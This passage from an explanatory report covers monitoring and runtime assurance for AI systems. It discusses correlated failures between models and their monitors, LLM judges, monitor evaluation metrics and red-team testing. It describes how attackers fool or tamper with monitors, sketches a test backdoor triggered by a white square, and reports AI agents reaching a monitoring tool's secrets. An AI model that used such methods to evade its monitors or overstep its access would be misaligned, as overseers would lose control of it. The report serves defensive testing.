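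The attribution to China has much less published support. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in it, but neither the report nor the summary gives any evidence. Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, gave some reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and that its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would have wanted. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose. China denied involvement, according to The Express Tribune.

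The overlap in infrastructure could be strong evidence, but outsiders can't assess it without the details. The working hours are weaker evidence because they fit many office workers in the same time zone, and anyone who wanted to look like a Chinese civil servant could work the same hours.

Critics mainly objected that they could not check the report. It contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or file names that other organisations can search for on their own systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made this point in a post quoted by CyberScoop, and added that existing tools could already detect the techniques Anthropic described. A security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* complained that the report gave no hint of how Anthropic had made the attribution. Klein replied that the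 company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted to know how often people had intervened and where the model had failed. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covers the related dispute over how much of the work Claude did alone. Some critics quoted in BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) called Anthropic's report "made up".

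Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American company's closely monitored model when it could have used a private one. She suggested that the group wanted publicity to send a message to Washington. The odd choice of model could also be a reason to doubt the attribution.

Most of these criticisms concern who the attackers were and how much Claude did for them. The National Academies committee's claim requires less evidence. To identify adversarial AI, Anthropic only had to show that someone was deliberately manipulating its system, and it could do that from its own logs without knowing the person's nationality. Outsiders haven't seen those logs either, but a false claim to be testing security, followed by real break-ins, is much easier to interpret than activity that follows office hours.

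Anthropic's September 2026 report is more cautiously worded, calling the 2025 campaign "suspected state-sponsored". It also warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because AI now lets individuals do what once required a well-funded team. For the suspected Russian group, the company published more of its reasons, including an operator's language and online handle, the choice of targets and the match with other organisations' public reports. It also included a section of indicators.

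### When the cause matters

A fence can act without any of this evidence, but the cause matters when someone has to decide what to do next. If a fence stopped an aircraft at the edge of the runway because of a dirty lens, a technician can clean the lens and return the aircraft to work. If an enemy caused the stop, cleaning the lens won't help, and the aircraft may be in danger again as soon as it moves.

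The certainty an operator needs depends on the cost of a mistake. Responding to an alarm is worthwhile if the odds that it is real are greater than the cost of responding to a false alarm divided by the loss that a correct response prevents. Suppose pausing a session wastes £5 of someone's time, and stopping an attack saves £1,000. Pausing is then worthwhile at odds above 1 to 200. Alarms from the monitor in the earlier example have odds of 1 to 105 of being real, so they justify a pause even though more than 99 per cent of them are false. Banning a customer requires odds of at least 1 to 5 if banning an innocent one costs £200.

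Responses aimed at an adversary need much stronger evidence. An air force that believes an enemy has corrupted its drones may ground the fleet, replace a supplier or retaliate. If the cause was a faulty update, the fleet stays grounded needlessly, and the fault may remain when it flies again. The opposite mistake is also dangerous. Engineers who treat an attack as a fault may repair the model and wipe the drones' memory, destroying the evidence that would have shown how the enemy got in.

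Anthropic followed roughly this order in responding to GTG-1002. It banned accounts during the investigation, which required evidence of misuse but not of who was responsible. It publicly blamed a state-sponsored group about two months after it first noticed the activity. The committee hoped to identify attacks in near real time so that operators could respond, but operators acting that quickly will usually have to choose a response that makes sense whether or not there is an adversary.

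## Whether the outer layer fails together with the AI

Investigators can trace an attack only if something has raised an alarm, so the outer layer has to keep working when the AI fails.

### When miss rates can be multiplied

Two components fail independently if the failure of one makes the failure of the other neither more nor less likely. In general, the chance that both fail on the same input is

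P(AI fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the AI has failed).

If the failures are independent, the second term is the monitor's ordinary failure rate, and a designer can multiply the two rates. Otherwise the product may be badly wrong.

Suppose one picture in ten is foggy, and a camera model and its monitor each fail on one foggy picture in ten and never in clear weather. If neither affects the other, both fail on 1 per cent of foggy pictures, which is 1 in 1,000 of all pictures. Each fails on 1 per cent of all pictures, so multiplying their overall failure rates would give only 1 in 10,000. They fail together more often than that because the same pictures are hard for both. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* traces this explanation to work by Eckhardt and Lee in 1985. Joint failures can also be rarer than multiplication predicts if different pictures are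 hard for each component. If the camera model failed only at night and the monitor only in bright sun, they would never fail together.

An adversary can choose the conditions in which to attack. In the fog example, the average chance of a joint failure is 1 in 1,000, but an adversary who waits for fog raises it to 1 in 100.

Having separate teams build the components does not make their failures independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programmers worked separately from the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Nogueira and colleagues have since found the same pattern in programs written by twelve language models. Combining five programs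 by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent.

Independence matters a great deal when there are many layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten would fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if their failures always coincided. In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested that several independent and overlapping layers of defence may be advisable for general-purpose AI. Adding layers is easy, but someone has to measure whether they are independent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticises the fact that everyone recommends layers without saying how much protection one adds.

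### A sensor shared by the AI and the fence

The vehicle in the earlier braking example travels at 14 m/s and needs 21 metres to stop. Suppose the AI and the fence both get the distance to an obstacle from one sensor, and an attack adds 5 metres to every reading. The fence triggers braking as designed when the sensor reports 21 metres, but the obstacle is really 16 metres away. The vehicle travels 7 metres during the delay, brakes over the remaining 9, and hits the obstacle at about 8.4 m/s (30 km/h).

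If the fence has its own laser, it acts when the true distance is 21 metres, and the vehicle stops in time. The two sensors' readings also differ by 5 metres, which is evidence of the attack, and a monitor that compares them can raise an alarm.

The designer still has to decide how to combine the readings. Averaging them leaves an error of 2.5 metres, so the fence acts at 18.5 metres and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s. Using the shorter distance prevents the crash, but it lets an attacker who controls either sensor halt the vehicle by reporting an obstacle that isn't there.

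Two separate sensors may also share a power supply or a computer, and a change to the scene may fool both. In the Collins runway system, someone who painted a false line might mislead both the neural network and the vision monitor. Because the vision monitor can correct the satellite monitor's position estimate, the error might spread to that estimate too.

### A better controller and a less effective monitor

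A monitor with its own sensor and software can still become less effective when the AI changes. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) demonstrated this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, where a neural network drove a car. The monitor's conventional software estimated the speed of objects ahead by comparing consecutive scans from a lidar, a laser scanner that the network did not use. The monitor triggered emergency braking when the car came too close to an object to brake safely.

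The team saved the network at five stages of training, C1 to C5, and tested each version on the same 2,400 trips. These varied in route, random events and the number of pedestrians and vehicles. Each test worked as follows:

1. The network drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination, while the team recorded its actions.
2. The team replayed the trip with the monitor running but unable to brake. They counted any alert more than two seconds before the crash as a false alarm.
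3. For the last two seconds, they let the monitor brake.
4. If the car avoided the collision, they counted a successful intervention.

The replay made the comparison fair. In an ordinary second run, an early false alarm could have slowed the car enough that it never met the hazard, so the team would not have learned whether the monitor could prevent that crash.

Terrosi and colleagues define coverage as the number of crashes the monitor prevented divided by the number that would have happened without it. The crash rate with the monitor is therefore the rate without it multiplied by (1 − coverage). The table gives crashes per kilometre for ordinary traffic and for traffic with twice as many vehicles.

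| Version | Ordinary traffic: crashes without monitor | Coverage | Crashes with monitor | Twice the vehicles: crashes without monitor | Coverage | Crashes with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| C2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| C3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| C4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
| C5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

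The monitor made every version safer, and C5 drove best on its own. But C5 crashed more often than C2 when both had the monitor. In traffic with twice as many vehicles, C5 had 26 per cent fewer crashes than C2 without the monitor but 18 per cent more with it. In ordinary traffic, the two differed by only 4 per cent with the monitor, which could be chance.

Averaged over the four traffic levels, the monitored car had 0.154 crashes per kilometre with C2 and 0.174 with C5. A tester who assumed the coverage measured on C2 still held for C5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for C5, 39 per cent too low.

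The monitor had not changed between versions. Terrosi and colleagues explain that the network had learned to avoid many of the hazards the monitor handled well, so a larger share of the remaining ones were too difficult for it. An invented example shows how this can make a vehicle more dangerous. Suppose a monitor catches every obstacle straight ahead but only half of the hazards that arise when the car swerves suddenly:

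| Per million kilometres | Old controller | New controller |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles straight ahead | 98 | 16 |
| Sudden swerves | 2 | 4 |
| All hazards | 100 | 20 |
| Coverage | 99% | 90% |
| Accidents | 1 | 2 |

The new controller causes a fifth as many hazards but twice as many accidents. Accidents increase only because it swerves more often. Lower coverage is not harmful in itself. If the new controller had kept the two swerves and reduced the other hazards to 18, coverage would have fallen to 95 per cent, but there would still have been one accident.

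The simulated car was far less safe than any real product, and the experiment did not allow the monitor's false alarms to cause crashes. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that the effect can happen, but make no claim about how common it is in real vehicles. Their evidence still shows that a monitor's coverage measured with one version of the AI may not hold for later versions.

An attack also changes which mistakes the AI makes, so the same reasoning applies even though the experiment involved no attacker. If an adversary can make the old controller in the example swerve at will, the relevant coverage is 50 per cent, however well the monitor handles ordinary driving. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) raises the related concern that, for advanced general-purpose AI, a monitor's signals may become less reliable as models and their users change.

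### Language models that judge other language models

Operators often use one language model to monitor another because a model can interpret text that a simple rule can't. If the two models learned from similar data by similar methods, they may make similar mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. When one model graded the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right if it would have given that answer too. The effect was stronger for models from the grader's own family.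 A buyer whose AI and monitor come from the same supplier therefore has reason to worry about shared mistakes.

Using a monitor from a different company than the AI may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

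Hossain and colleagues convert such results into an effective number of judges,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err on the same items. For these three judges ρ was 0.56, so together they provided about as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small, freely available ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were often wrong, and the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models from different companies.

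*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar loss on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of the 51 may be disputed cases rather than clear errors, because the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people chose.

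Neither experiment involved catching attacks. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) comes closer. It tests monitors on 1,119 actions proposed by AI agents, 560 of which should be blocked. The monitors are four language models and a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for known patterns.

Two Claude models each missed 10.5 per cent of the bad actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same 1.1 per cent, but they both missed the same 5.2 per cent. The rules missed 13.4 per cent. The rules and one of those models both missed the same 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

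Yang expresses this as the number of independent layers that would give the same result, ln P / ln g, where P is the share that every layer missed and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. For the two Claude models, that is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers. On a stricter count that also treats referring an action to a person as a miss, any two language models were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the rules combined with any one model were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. Choosing models from different companies gave no clear advantage.

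A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth on the strict count, but caught nothing that any panel of three language models had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86 per cent of the bad actions by itself, yet it caught two or three of those that each panel had missed.

These results favour combining different kinds of monitor, with some reservations. Developers had used some of the test actions to adjust the rules. On a separate set, mostly about cloud systems and software infrastructure, the rules missed 53 per cent of the bad actions, compared with about 6 per cent on the others. Yang detected no link between the rules' errors and the models' errors, but had too little data to show that they were independent. The test also didn't include an attacker trying to find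 actions that every layer would miss.

A monitor that uses a different kind of AI model may still make the same errors as the AI it watches. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper AI models built to make decisions, and found that the two kinds made correlated errors when marking work against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Yang's rules differ more fundamentally because they only match patterns in text and use no AI model's output.

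### The outer layer as a target

An intruder can also attack the outer layer directly, because it is usually software with settings, records and a way to install updates. Suppose a fence reads its 21-metre limit from a file, and an intruder changes the number to 16. The vehicle then crashes at the same speed as with the falsified sensor, although every sensor is working properly. The fence's log would record that it acted at its set limit.

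Some monitors keep relearning what is normal. An attacker may be able to corrupt that process, as spammers tried to do with Gmail's filter, until the monitor accepts activity that should raise an alarm. Adaptive attackers, who know about the outer layer and plan for it, have repeatedly defeated published detectors that performed well against fixed attacks.

Yang points out that prompt injection can also target a language model used as a monitor, because the attacker may have written the text the monitor reads. Prompt injection doesn't work on a rule that only searches for patterns, but an attacker who knows the rules can look for an action that none of them matches.

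An attacker may alter logs to hide an intrusion, and may also read them for confidential material the AI has handled. The monitor's passwords need protection too, since OpenAI's agents reached some secrets belonging to the company's monitoring tool in July 2026.

If the AI and its monitor receive updates through the same account, an attacker who takes over that account can change both, and operators may not notice. During Yang's experiment, the service answered 50 of 112 batches of requests to one judge with a different model version from the one requested. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was a field recording which model had answered. Nobody had attacked the service, but an operator who did not save that field could not have known which model was checking the agent's actions. Signed updates and separate accounts reduce the risk of tampering. Each update, malicious or not, is a reason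 to test the system again.

The designer also has to decide what happens when the monitor stops responding. If the AI carries on without it, an attacker can remove the protection by crashing the monitor, but if the AI stops, the attacker can disable the whole system the same way. Stopping is usually the better choice for a taxiing aircraft, but an aircraft in flight needs a backup controller that can take over.

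### What a simple monitor can guarantee

Defenders of runtime assurance can reply that these problems mainly affect complicated monitors. A fence that calculates a braking distance needs only a few lines of code, so engineers can inspect every line. The fence's mistakes are also unlikely to resemble those of a neural network.

Reliability theory gives this reply a more exact form. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a system in which either of two components can bring about a safe state. One is complicated, and engineers can only estimate how often it fails. The other is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may be perfect, meaning that it never fails. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, give the resulting bound:

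P(system fails) ≤ P(complicated component fails) × P(simple component is not perfect).

The second term is the probability that the fence is imperfect, not the rate at which it fails. Suppose the AI fails on 1 occasion in 1,000 and engineers are 99 per cent sure that the fence is perfect. The chance that both fail is then at most 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. If the engineers knew only that the fence worked on 99 per cent of occasions, they could not multiply the numbers this way, because the fence might fail on exactly the occasions when the AI does.

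The bound remains useful even if an attacker can make the AI fail every time. The first term rises to 1, but a perfect fence still works, so the chance of an accident is at most the 1 per cent chance that the fence is flawed. This protection disappears if the attacker can change the fence or falsify its sensor, since even perfect software will act too late if it receives the wrong distance.

Simpler monitors usually cover fewer hazards. The lidar monitor that Terrosi and colleagues tested used no machine learning, and it prevented between 54 and 76 per cent of crashes, depending on the controller and the traffic. Some of its failures may be due to its particular design, but a monitor that uses only distance and speed will struggle with hazards that appear too suddenly to brake for. Other tasks, such as identifying enemy vehicles, have no simple rule that a monitor could apply.

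A weak monitor can still be worth adding if its errors are independent. One of the Claude models missed 10.5 per cent of bad actions. If it were paired with an independent rule set that missed half of them, the pair would miss 0.105 × 0.5, or about 5.3 per cent. The two Claude models together missed almost the same share, 5.2 per cent, although the second Claude model was far more accurate than the rule set would be.

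A designer can use a simple fence for the limits that engineers can write down and a more capable monitor for everything else, as long as the monitor can't overrule the fence. If the monitor can slow or stop the vehicle but can't cancel the fence's braking command, an attacker who takes over the monitor can cause needless stops, but the vehicle will still brake at 21 metres.

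## What testing an outer layer has to cover

Engineers can read every line of a simple fence's code, but they need trials to find out how late a sensor reading will arrive, how a trained monitor will handle a new kind of input, and whether a tired operator will answer an alarm. The premise of testing is that these trials can show how the outer layer will perform against an attacker who has not yet acted.

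### Making the model fail on purpose

The National Academies committee proposes a trial of this kind for backdoors. Testers can't try every trigger, so the committee suggests that they make the model fail through a simulated backdoor and check that the monitor detects the failure. It gives no procedure, but for a vehicle-recognition model on a surveillance drone, a test team could work as follows:

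1. Train a second copy of the model with a backdoor, for example one that makes it label any lorry with a white square on its roof as civilian.
2. Check that the copy is as accurate as the clean model on ordinary pictures. If it is worse, the monitor has an easier task than a careful attacker would give it.
3. Run both models on the same recorded flights, with and without the white square, and don't tell the monitor's designers which run is which.
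4. Record every alarm and how long it took.

The team needs all four combinations to interpret an alarm:

| Model | White square in the picture | What an alarm means |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | A false alarm |
| Clean | Yes | The monitor responds to the square itself, since the label is right |
| Backdoored | No | A false alarm, or a side effect of the backdoor |
| Backdoored | Yes | Probably a detection of the wrong label, if the other runs raised no alarm |

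A monitor that responds to the square might still be useful, but it would probably miss a trigger that looks ordinary.

Testers can save work by replacing some of the model's labels with wrong ones instead of using the backdoor. This is enough to test a monitor that compares the labels with radar, but it can't test one that reads the model's internal activity, because that activity would stay normal.

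The committee proposes monitors only for backdoors that lower a model's overall performance. Testers should try the monitor on a backdoor of that kind and on one that changes only a few labels on a critical day. Because the testers choose the trigger in both cases, a pass shows that the steps from a wrong answer to an alarm work, but not what share of real backdoors the monitor would catch.

### What the Pentagon tells its testers

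The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) came out in February. If runtime assurance can switch from the AI model to a more dependable alternative, testers have to verify that:

- the monitor correctly identifies, in real time, when the model is dependable and when it isn't
- the system switches to the alternative, and back again, quickly and reliably
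- the alternative does the job adequately in the cases where it takes over
- the parts don't interact in harmful ways
- if a person is the alternative, problems of attention, fatigue, response time or bias don't get in the way
- everything works with the power and cooling available.

It is easy to test a fallback under the wrong conditions. Suppose a drone navigates by camera and falls back on satellite positioning. If the camera fails mostly among tall buildings, where satellite signals are also poor, testing the fallback over open fields will make it look better than it is.

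The Department of Defense warns that runtime assurance can make it harder to diagnose why a system performed badly, because there are more parts to consider. An outer layer could therefore make an attack harder to trace unless the layer also keeps good records. None of the six checks is specifically about attacks, and the department left AI-specific cyber risks for a later edition of a separate guidebook.

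The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) calls runtime assurance a deterministic "wrapper" around the system under test, with the authority to intervene and bring it to a safe state. Deterministic means that the same inputs always lead to the same response. However, the department allows the wrapper to use machine learning to detect anomalies. Engineers can't verify a trained detector the way they would verify a braking calculation, so testers have to treat that part of the wrapper as another AI model.

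The department lists several drawbacks. The wrapper complicates the design, uses computing power that the system may need, and must itself be verified. Safe limits that depend on many quantities at once are also hard to define and to check in real time. The guidebook has no figures for these drawbacks, so a buyer has to measure them on the particular system.

Testers can also use the wrapper as safety equipment, trying riskier manoeuvres if it will take over before a crash. But a wrapper that intervenes early keeps them from seeing what the AI would have done next, so they should record the AI's command at every takeover and replay the case in a simulator.

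The department says a wrapper adds protection against adversaries, for example by countering corrupted code and verifying commands, but gives no detection rate.

### What to measure

To illustrate the measurements, suppose a neural network steers the hypothetical blood-sample drone by camera. The outer layer uses its own satellite receiver to check that the drone stays in a corridor around the planned route. If the drone leaves the corridor, the outer layer makes it hover and alerts an operator. The drone must never get more than 200 metres outside the corridor.

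Suppose testers simulate 300 attacks. The monitor raises an alarm in 285 of them, the alarm comes early enough in 270, and the recovery succeeds in 255. The detection rate is 95 per cent, but coverage is 85 per cent. Testers who report only the detection rate leave out 30 attacks that the monitor detected but the outer layer failed to stop.

**Detection by type of attack.** An average detection rate can hide a serious weakness. In the runway experiment, Dario and colleagues' monitor of four image properties caught every error under heavy defocus blur, but only about 16 per cent of errors under medium frosted blur. These were accidental kinds of damage, but an attacker who knew the results would choose the frosted blur. Testers should therefore report detection rates separately for each type and strength of attack.

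**False alarms in ordinary operation.** The Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical detector whose developers are rewarded only for detecting attacks. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that the detector may raise too many false alarms to be usable. When a monitor checks many readings during a flight, testers should also count false alarms per flight instead of per reading, because rare errors add up.

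**Time to alarm.** At 20 m/s, with braking at 4 m/s², the drone needs 50 metres to stop. That leaves 150 metres, or 7.5 seconds, for the alarm and the switch. Suppose 95 alarms in 100 come within 4 seconds and the other five take 12. The average is at most 4.4 seconds, within the 7.5-second limit, but the drone goes too far in the five slow cases. Testers have to report the slowest alarms as well as the average.

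**Success of the recovery.** Testers have to start recoveries in strong gusts, with little charge and at full speed away from the corridor, because a drone that hovers perfectly on a calm day with a full battery may fail in those conditions. They also have to test returning control to the AI. If the attack is still under way, the drone may leave the corridor again as soon as the AI regains control.

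**Effect on the task.** The hospital wants to know how many samples arrive late or not at all because of the outer layer. Testers can find out by simulating the same routes with and without the layer. A false alarm that causes a 30-second hover matters much less than one that ends the flight.

**Human response.** An operator who expects an attack in the next ten minutes will do better than one who has watched harmless flights all week, so trials should be unannounced, sometimes late in a shift, and mixed in with the usual number of false alarms. Testers should score the operator's decision as well as the reaction time. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff received a real warning about their agents and judged that they didn't need to stop the run. The drone also has to hover while the operator reads the alert, because it would otherwise travel 400 metres in 20 seconds of reading.

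**Failure of the monitor itself.** In the September guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends failure path testing, in which testers deliberately cause problems such as invalid inputs, lost connections, crashes and memory shortages, then check that the system reports the error and recovers safely. For the drone, they could freeze the monitor in mid-flight. A frozen monitor raises no alarms, so the flight looks safe unless something else checks that the monitor is still running. The monitor could send a signal every second, and the flight controller could make the drone hover if three in a row are missing.

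### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

Testers need to compare monitors that catch different errors and cause different amounts of disruption. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures for this. In their simplest form, each is a share of all inputs:

- Safety Gain is the share on which the AI is wrong and the monitor rejects its answer.
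- Residual Hazard is the share on which the AI is wrong and the monitor accepts its answer.
- Availability Cost is the share on which the AI is right and the monitor rejects its answer.

Suppose the drone's network processes 1,000 pictures and gets 100 wrong. A monitor rejects 70 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones. Its Safety Gain is 0.07, its Residual Hazard is 0.03 and its Availability Cost is 0.09. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to 0.10, the error rate without a monitor. The detection rate for errors is 0.07 / 0.10, or 70 per cent, and the false-alarm rate is 90 / 900, or 10 per cent.

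This version treats every error as equally dangerous. The general definitions use two scores, one for safety and one for progress with the mission, and average the differences over all the test cases:

- Safety Gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- Residual Hazard = safety with a perfect AI − safety with the real AI and its monitor
- Availability Cost = mission progress without the monitor − mission progress with it

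Suppose 20 of the 100 errors are missed obstacles, each with a hazard of 1, and the other 80 are small position errors with a hazard of 0.1. The total hazard is 28, or 0.028 per picture. Monitor A is the one above, and monitor B catches fewer errors but more of the dangerous ones:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed obstacles caught, out of 20 | 5 | 18 |
| Position errors caught, out of 80 | 65 | 22 |
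| Safety Gain, all errors equal | 0.070 | 0.040 |
| Residual Hazard, all errors equal | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| Safety Gain, weighted by hazard | 0.0115 | 0.0202 |
| Residual Hazard, weighted by hazard | 0.0165 | 0.0078 |
| Availability Cost | 0.090 | 0.090 |

A tester who counts errors would choose A, although B removes 72 per cent of the hazard and A only 41 per cent. Weighting errors by harm matters even more for an attack, because the attacker will try to cause the most harmful ones.

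Guerin and colleagues show how much the scoring can change the result. They simulated a car that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians and brakes when one is in its way. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while the team degraded the images with rain, glare, noise or other effects. A monitor stopped the car if the image lost too much contrast or an object appeared implausibly between frames.

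The monitor looked good when the team scored it on the detector's errors, with a Safety Gain of 0.187, a Residual Hazard of 0.060 and an Availability Cost of 0.065. When they scored it on accidents and driving time, Safety Gain fell to 0.075, Residual Hazard rose to 0.075 and Availability Cost rose to 0.800. The monitor had prevented only half of the accidents, and the car had lost 80 per cent of its driving time. One alarm was enough to end a run, so even a few false alarms could greatly reduce driving time. The monitor prevented about four accidents out of eight, which is too small a sample to estimate its coverage precisely, but the loss of driving time is clear.

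Tests also have to cover what happens after the alarm, because a rejection can make a system less safe. In another of their experiments, a drone in trouble picks a landing site from a picture, and a monitor checks each candidate. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80 per cent of the hazard when scored on candidate sites, but only about a third when scored on where the drone would actually have landed, partly because it sometimes rejected a good site when there was no other.

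Researchers have since applied the three measures to other systems, for example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025). The measures also show the danger of testing under only one kind of condition. On undamaged runway pictures, two of the monitors that Dario and colleagues tested had almost the same Safety Gain, about 0.04. The one that read the model's internal values had an Availability Cost of 0.066, compared with 0.150 for the one that checked image properties. A buyer who saw only these results would reasonably choose the monitor of internal values. Under the heaviest random noise, however, its Safety Gain was 0.047, while the image-property monitor rejected every picture and had a Safety Gain of 0.816.

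### Setting a threshold for an unknown attack

Testers can measure any of this only after someone has chosen the monitor's threshold. The usual method is to collect examples, try every possible threshold on them and keep the one that best balances catching errors with accepting right answers. It is hard to choose these examples when nobody knows what the attack will look like.

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, compared four sets of tuning data. They tested 24 combinations of monitor, image classifier and dataset against nine threats, one at a time, which made 216 comparisons. The threats were three sets of unfamiliar classes, three kinds of image damage and three evasion attacks. The tests used only pictures that the team had kept out of the tuning data.

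| Tuning data | What the designer knows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | Nothing about the threat | The best choice if the threat is unknown |
| Ordinary pictures and the threat in the final test | Exactly what is coming | The best result overall |
| Ordinary pictures and the eight other threats | What threats in general look like | No better than ordinary pictures alone, and worse on one measure |
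| Ordinary pictures and all nine threats | The real threat is one of many | About the same as with the eight other threats |

A wide collection of attacks may not prepare a monitor well for a new one. After looking closely at one example, Dang and colleagues suggest that a varied collection spreads the scores out too much, so the best threshold for the whole collection is a poor one for any particular threat. They think a narrower collection, such as evasion attacks only, might work better, but they did not test this.

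The results also depend on what "best balance" means. The team first used a common measure called F1, which led to a threshold that rejected every picture in 116 of 864 experiments. Without knowledge of the threat, they recommend the geometric mean,

√(detection rate × share of right answers accepted).

A monitor that rejects everything has a detection rate of 1 but accepts no right answers, so it scores 0.

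This measure suits a balanced test better than a search for rare attacks. A monitor that detects 90 per cent of errors and accepts 90 per cent of right answers scores 0.90, while one that detects 60 per cent and accepts 99.9 per cent scores 0.77. But when attacks are rare, nearly all of the first monitor's alarms will be false. An operator looking for rare attacks would do better to decide how many false alarms staff can handle, set the threshold on ordinary data to match, and then measure how many attacks the monitor catches.

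The experiment also casts doubt on many published results. Researchers often split one collection of attacks in two, tune the monitor on one half and test it on the other, so the monitor is tested on the same types of attack it was tuned on. Testers should hold back at least one whole type of attack from the designers, as TrojAI's organisers held back their test models, and report results for known and unknown types separately.

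### How many trials are enough

Suppose the monitor catches every attack in 300 trials. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If it missed 1 per cent of attacks, the chance of seeing no misses would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, we solve

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives p = 0.0099. Testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below about 1 per cent. A handy approximation for n trials without a miss is 3/n, so a limit of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials. A single miss in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

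The trials have to be independent. If a team takes 30 attacks and makes ten slight variations of each, the variations of a given attack may all succeed or fail together. In the worst case the team has only 30 independent trials, and the limit is about 10 per cent. The same problem arises in tests of human response if three operators handle all 300 alarms.

Splitting the trials between types of attack also weakens the result. If 300 trials cover five types equally, each type gets 60, and its limit is about 5 per cent. A team that wants a limit of 1 per cent for every type needs 1,500 trials. Running that many is practical in a simulator but rarely with real aircraft, so the team has to use a smaller number of real flights to show that the simulator is accurate.

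Most importantly, the limit applies only to attacks like those in the sample. Suppose a monitor catches every attack in a test library except those of one type, which make up 0.5 per cent of the library. A random sample of 300 attacks has a 22 per cent chance of containing none of that type, in which case the monitor gets a perfect score. Even if the score is fair for the whole library, an adversary who finds that type can use it every time, and the miss rate becomes 100 per cent. The premise about testing is therefore sound for a stated list of attacks on a stated version of the system, but more trials cannot extend the result to attacks that nobody thought to include.

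### Red teams that know the monitor

A red team with full knowledge of the outer layer can narrow this gap but not close it. The testers give the team the design documents, the thresholds and a working copy of the monitor, and ask how much harm the team can do without raising an alarm. For the delivery drone, the team might find that it can delay a flight by four minutes or land the samples on the wrong pad. This is more useful to the hospital than another detection rate because it describes the worst outcome that a skilled opponent found.

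It also helps to test with a second team that has only the information an outsider could get. If the informed team succeeds and the second fails, the protection depends on keeping the design secret, which may work for years but could fail if one laptop is stolen.

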